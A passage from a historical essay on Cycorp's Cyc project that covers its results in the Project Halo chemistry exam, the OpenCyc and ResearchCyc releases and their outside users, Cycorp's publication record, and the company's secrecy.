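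Steps like the last one accumulate in a longer calculation, and some of Cyc's explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that the chemistry was hard to find. "Calculations are correct but once again buried" was a typical comment. All three professors thought SRI's explanations were the best, and they found Cycorp's the hardest to understand.

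OpenHalo was also the slowest system. It ran for more than 12 hours, during which a memory fault crashed the server. Ontoprise's system took about two hours to complete the exam and SRI's about five. All three teams later improved their systems and ran the exam again. Ontoprise's time fell to nine minutes and SRI's to 30 minutes, while OpenHalo's rose to about 27 hours. The size of OpenHalo's knowledge base explains some of this difference.

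### A hundred times the knowledge

The pilot's most important finding about Cyc was that Cycorp could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge in OpenHalo, whose knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others. Staff from all three teams wrote the report with Vulcan, so this finding is hard to dismiss as a rival's opinion. Two of the Cycorp staff who helped write the report had been project managers for KRAKEN.

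Common sense had the best chance to help on the free-form questions. Some went slightly beyond the syllabus and required a system to use a little everyday knowledge or reason about its own methods. Vulcan included them partly to see whether the broader knowledge of Cycorp and SRI would help. SRI did well on them, but Cycorp did not. The report describes Cycorp's result as surprising and suggests that its engineers may have been unable to use what Cyc knew.

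In Cycorp's defence, OpenHalo contained only part of Cyc. The 14,000 concepts it took from Cyc were about 7% of the 190,000 that the full system had by late 2004, and many of them were there to help produce English explanations. The exam therefore cannot show how the full Cyc would have done. But Cycorp's engineers chose which concepts to add, presumably those they thought most useful.

Cycorp's lack of chemists was a handicap. SRI had four, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws, and Cycorp and Ontoprise both said later that they would use chemists if they did it again. But Ontoprise, which also had no chemists, still finished ahead of Cycorp.

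Cycorp lost marks because the professors preferred short explanations, but that does not account for the correctness scores. The shortage of time is an even weaker excuse, because all three teams had the same four months, and a large stock of ready-made knowledge should be most valuable when there is little time to write more.

A better defence is that the exam was a poor test of common sense. Vulcan had chosen a self-contained part of chemistry, where a few hundred precise rules were enough to answer many of the questions. Lenat argued that common sense helps when a program meets something its builders did not foresee, but most of this exam covered textbook material.

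But some questions went wrong in unexpected ways. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut finds the concentration of hydrogen ions by multiplying the acid's constant (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) by its concentration (10⁻⁵) and taking the square root. This gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or a pH of 7.4, but an acid in water should have a pH below 7. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water, which outnumber those from the phenol in such a dilute solution.

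All three systems failed this question badly. Noticing that an acid has come out alkaline is much like noticing that an employee's hiring date is before her birth, the kind of error Lenat said Cyc would catch. The report attributed the failures to the systems' inability to reason about their own problem-solving methods. If so, more facts about the world would not have been enough.

### After the pilot

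The work cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. According to the report, this cost had to fall sharply before a Digital Aristotle would be practical, and Cycorp had not yet shown that it could put its new chemistry knowledge back into the full Cyc. It was therefore unclear whether later projects would benefit.

Vulcan planned a second phase of 30 months, in which scientists would enter knowledge in chemistry, biology and physics with little help from knowledge engineers. DARPA had pursued the same aim with KRAKEN. Vulcan was still funding Halo in 2010, when *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues) described the Digital Aristotle as a "distant target". At least six of its 15 authors had worked on SRI's system for the pilot, but none of the 15 was among Cycorp's contributors to the pilot report, which suggests that the company was no longer involved.

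## What outsiders could inspect: OpenCyc, ResearchCyc and the published record

Outsiders could also try parts of Cyc. Cycorp gave away OpenCyc from 2002 to 2017, and from 2006 it let researchers use a larger version, ResearchCyc, for free. Its staff also published several dozen papers.

### OpenCyc

Cycorp announced OpenCyc in March 2001 and planned to release it on 1 July. Cover Pages, a website about data standards, reported that Lenat presented it as support for the Semantic Web, Tim Berners-Lee's plan to publish data in forms that programs could combine. Lenat mainly intended people to build applications on top of OpenCyc or use it to translate between different systems of concepts. For example, if two hospitals had different names for the same operation, each could link its name to the same OpenCyc concept.

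Lenat also hoped that OpenCyc would attract the internet volunteers he had forecast. According to Liu, he expected them to enter 10 million assertions in 2002, several times what Cyc then contained. Nothing on that scale happened, and Liu found only one attempt at crowdsourcing, a game called FACTory that Cycorp launched in 2005. Players marked statements as true, false or nonsensical, or chose "don't know", and scored points based on the majority's answer. Lenat said that some people played for 50 hours a month, but Liu found no figure for how much knowledge Cyc gained from them.

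Some accounts date OpenCyc's first release to 2001 and others to 2002 because Cycorp released it in pieces. The project page, *OpenCyc / News* (Lefkowitz 2009), shows that in June 2001 Cycorp published about 3,000 high-level concepts and relations, without rules or an inference engine. Most of these were already public. The first working version, 0.6, came out on 4 April 2002 after several missed deadlines. In a notice two weeks earlier, Cycorp admitted that OpenCyc had sometimes taken a "back seat to other more urgent company demands".

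Many accounts say this version had 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, the figures Cycorp had promised in 2001. OSDN, a software directory, lists version 0.6 with 9,000 concepts and 100,000 facts.

| Version | Date | Concepts | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | April 2002 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | March 2005 | 47,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.0 | August 2006 | 260,000 | 1.8 million |
| 4.0 | June 2012 | 239,000 | 2.1 million |

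Cycorp described OpenCyc 1.0 as containing the entire Cyc ontology. The public version grew little after that, although Cycorp may have changed how it counted. The figures for version 4.0 come from Cycorp's *OpenCyc* home page.

OpenCyc gave outsiders most of Cyc's vocabulary but left out most of the rules. Its facts were mainly classifications. OpenCyc's entry for "philosopher", for example, describes a person who habitually thinks about questions such as what we can know. A program can reason with the classification of philosophers as people, but the rest of the description is an English note for human readers. Lenat and Marcus's example of the smiling parent depends on rules about love and accomplishment, which classifications can't replace.

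Cycorp divided the knowledge base into three parts, according to its handbook for knowledge engineers, which Liu quotes. One part was public, and a larger part was available to organisations that worked with Cycorp on DARPA contracts. Cycorp kept a small third part to itself because it concerned confidential commercial work or was still experimental.

Cycorp also withheld the source code of the inference engine, giving users only a compiled program. When OSNews announced the 2006 version in *OpenCyc 1.0 Released*, a reader objected that OpenCyc was not really "open". Outsiders could measure how fast the program ran, but they could not study how it picked out the relevant rules, the difficulty Davis had pointed to.

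### Why Cycorp withdrew it

Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in about March 2017. The company said on its website that releasing a fragment had led to divergence, and that users and the wider technical community had mistaken the fragment for Cyc. The complaint is reasonable, since someone who tried OpenCyc and saw little common-sense reasoning could easily have concluded that Cyc had none. But this risk had existed since OpenCyc was first released, so it does not explain why Cycorp acted in 2017.

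In 2016 Cycorp and Lucid were presenting Cyc as ready for business, and Liu believes Cycorp closed whatever did not help it make money.

Mike Bergman, a developer who had built his own products partly from OpenCyc, also suspected a commercial cause, but thought it was Lucid's failure. His *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc* (2017) reports that Lucid failed in 2016 after hundreds of millions of dollars in expected investment did not arrive. That summer, senior people at Cycorp had still been calling a new version of OpenCyc "imminent". The people who had championed OpenCyc inside the company had also left. If Bergman is right, Cycorp dropped OpenCyc because it was short of money and attention, not to protect a growing business. Bergman asked Cycorp for its reasons and got no reply.

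### ResearchCyc

ResearchCyc was a better basis for testing Cyc. Cycorp issued a trial version in February 2005 and version 1.0 in July 2006. ResearchCyc contained more knowledge about how concepts relate to one another, a large dictionary, and tools for translating between English and CycL. Universities and companies could use it for free for research, though again without the source code. Cycorp offered prizes for publications and proposals that used ResearchCyc or OpenCyc. Liu believes ResearchCyc ended in about 2019, without an announcement.

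ResearchCyc was free to access but not easy to use. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran examined this problem in *Usability of upper level ontologies* (2010), having earlier published *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007). One difficulty they described, in a passage that Liu quotes, was choosing a microtheory for a new assertion. By then Cyc had over 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels below BaseKB, the most general one.

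A user adding a fact about coats to ResearchCyc had to choose a microtheory for it. The microtheory for clothing belongs under the one for artefacts, which belongs under another for the vocabulary of artefacts, which belongs under BaseKB. But ResearchCyc also listed every microtheory directly under BaseKB, so a user could not tell from these direct links where anything belonged. Conesa and his colleagues found that even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a trivial fact. The forms in the terrorism project presumably made this choice for the specialists.

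Cycorp did teach newcomers, at a price. In 2009 it charged $1,900 for a three-day introductory course in Austin.

### Who used them

Liu concludes that neither version had substantial applications and that Cyc "saw minimal use in AI research". Bergman estimates that people downloaded OpenCyc at least 60,000 times, and perhaps more than 100,000. Downloads are better evidence of curiosity than of use, but some groups did build on what they downloaded.

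The clearest case of outside use is the group led by Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. In *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, Forbus (2019) recommends the ontology to anyone who wants to understand more deeply how to represent knowledge. The group's knowledge base, NextKB, incorporates the ontology and also draws on WordNet, a large database of English words, and the group's own additions, according to the Qualitative Reasoning Group's *NextKB* page. The group uses NextKB in CogSketch, which interprets sketches, and Case Mapper, which finds analogies. Anyone may reuse NextKB's data with attribution.

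This use is real and lasting, but Forbus was not a complete outsider. He wrote a paper with a Cycorp researcher in 2005, and Lenat was a lead investigator on one of Northwestern's government projects. Because NextKB runs on Northwestern's own reasoning software, FIRE, its success is evidence that Cyc's concepts are well designed, but not that Cyc's inference engines work well.

Bergman's products also used OpenCyc for its classifications. About 99% of UMBEL, a vocabulary for linking concepts on the web, came directly from OpenCyc. A later product, KBpedia, kept some of the classifications but replaced the most general concepts. Bergman disagreed with the importance Cyc gave to whether things are tangible and with how it distinguished events, actions and situations.

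Other researchers used Cyc in experiments. Sarjant and colleagues (2009), cited by Liu, added 30% to ResearchCyc's common-sense knowledge. They extracted possible facts with simple methods, such as matching text patterns and reading encyclopedia summary boxes, and had Cyc check them. In *Automatic Ontology Matching Via Upper Ontologies*, Mascardi, Locoro and Rosso (2009) tested the kind of translation Lenat had proposed in the hospital-style case. Their programs matched concepts from two ontologies by linking both to a general one, such as OpenCyc. From the results, the researchers identified when this gave a significant advantage.

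*Linked Data Quality of DBpedia, Freebase, OpenCyc, Wikidata, and YAGO* (Färber, Bartscherer and colleagues, 2017) set out criteria for data quality and compared the five public databases named in its title. *Which Knowledge Graph Is Best for Me?* (Färber and Rettinger, 2018) summarised that work for developers choosing between them. Both papers describe the five as "extensively in use", which is hard to reconcile with Liu's "minimal".

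But this kind of data-quality comparison cannot show whether Cyc could draw sensible conclusions from general knowledge, the ability that was meant to set it apart. DBpedia takes its data from Wikipedia and is mainly useful for facts about particular people, places and organisations. OpenCyc 4.0 covered only about 13,000 people and 19,000 places, because Lenat's priority was the general knowledge that encyclopedias leave out.

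Liu is therefore too dismissive of Cyc's vocabulary, which people still use. Liu's judgement fits the reasoning system better. A thorough search found no applications that used OpenCyc's web service, which let other programs send it questions.

### What Cycorp published

Cycorp's *Publications*, the company's own list, has 75 entries from 1990 to 2019.

| Period | Publications | Average per year |
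|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1995–2001 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2002–2006 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 2007–2012 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 2013–2019 | 11 | 1.6 |

Cycorp published the most papers in years when it had heavy government funding. Five of its 13 papers in 2005 were for a single conference on intelligence analysis. Output fell as the company moved towards commercial customers, who have less reason to pay for research papers. Of the last 11 publications, three are opinion pieces by Lenat and five are about searching large knowledge bases more efficiently.

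Liu complains that papers about Cyc usually describe ways of adding knowledge and rarely ways of using it, but the publication list does not quite support this. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the 70 publications since 1995 are about adding knowledge and slightly more are about applications. Many of those applications, however, were research projects for intelligence analysts, and only the two papers about the Cleveland Clinic clearly concern a named customer outside government. Another ten or so publications deal with making Cyc reason faster. The rest are mostly essays, general descriptions and papers on how to represent particular kinds of knowledge.

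No title on the list indicates an evaluation of Cyc as a whole, but Cycorp's researchers did measure parts of it. In 2006, for example, they reported on a program that translated English into CycL, and the people who checked its output judged about half of the sentences correct. The list omits the report on Project Halo, the main published comparison of Cyc with other systems, even though Cycorp's staff helped write it. This may be an oversight, since the list also lacks Lenat's last paper.

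Cycorp was involved in public benchmarks twice, though neither tested Cyc directly. Two of its researchers co-authored an entry for TRECVID 2011, a video search contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. The entry belonged to a team from SRI-Sarnoff, so its score would reveal little about Cyc. In 2008 Lefkowitz, then at Cycorp, announced a set of challenges based on Cyc's knowledge for a competition between theorem provers, programs that search for logical proofs. The challenges tested how well other people's programs could reason with Cyc's assertions.

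The most surprising gap is the Winograd schema challenge, because Lenat often cited it as a test of real understanding. Liu found no published score for Cyc. Solving each problem requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. In 2019 Lenat was still telling Wolfram that Cyc and Wolfram's question-answering system could solve the challenge together.

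Davis had suggested an easier option if existing tests did not suit Cyc, which was for Cycorp to design its own task and show Cyc doing it well. He mentioned IBM's Watson, which had impressed people by succeeding at a task its makers chose. Cycorp published demonstrations, but nothing comparable to Watson's public win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

### The missing documentation

Liu says that between 2014 and 2016 Cycorp removed most public information about Cyc from the web, including tutorials, vocabulary lists and the knowledge engineers' handbook. By 2016, only people with registered commercial accounts could read the documentation. Liu based this on the last working copies of pages in the Internet Archive, and has since put copies of much of the material online.

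Bergman supports part of this account, confirming that the Cyc Foundation, a nonprofit set up to promote OpenCyc, closed quietly in 2015. But some of the losses began earlier and look more like neglect. In November 2012, five months after the release of version 4.0, Idehen (2012) asked on a mailing list what had happened to OpenCyc's web service, which had not worked "for quite some time".

Liu's claim that only marketing material survived is also too strong. Cycorp's list of publications includes papers from 2019, so the company was still maintaining the list after the supposed purge. Most of what disappeared was practical material that an outsider would need to run and test Cyc.

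### Cycorp's reasons for secrecy

Lenat told Business Insider in 2014 that Cycorp had kept a very low profile, "mostly intentionally". With no outside investors, it had little need for publicity. He also thought that academia rewarded quick papers over the long, hard work that AI required.

catpolice, the online name of someone who described Cycorp from the inside, wrote that Lenat was "weirdly unimpressed" by open source and saw little point in spending money to involve anyone who was not a potential investor. Attempts to revive OpenCyc lost out to paid projects. The account is anonymous, but it fits Cycorp's own admission in 2002 that more urgent work had delayed the first release.

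Lenat's reluctance to share code also predates the company. He never published the code of AM and Eurisko, the two discovery programs he was known for before Cyc. According to Liu, Lenat often said the code was lost, but people found it in Stanford's backups after his death.

Confidentiality agreements explain the lack of results from customers, and fear of competitors explains the closed source code. Neither prevents a company from publishing a test score, which need not reveal code or customer data. A small staff with paying customers might well neglect manuals and free software, but Cycorp still produced 70 publications, and one of them could have reported a score on the Winograd challenge.

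Outside researchers are partly responsible. ResearchCyc was free for about 13 years, and they could have devised their own tests without Cycorp's permission. The system was hard to learn, which probably put many of them off, and the loss of the documentation made it harder.

The most likely remaining explanation is that Cyc read English poorly. Most public tests of common sense consist of written questions, so a poor score might have reflected Cyc's reading more than its reasoning. But Cycorp could have translated a few hundred Winograd problems into logic by hand, a workaround it already knew from Project Halo.
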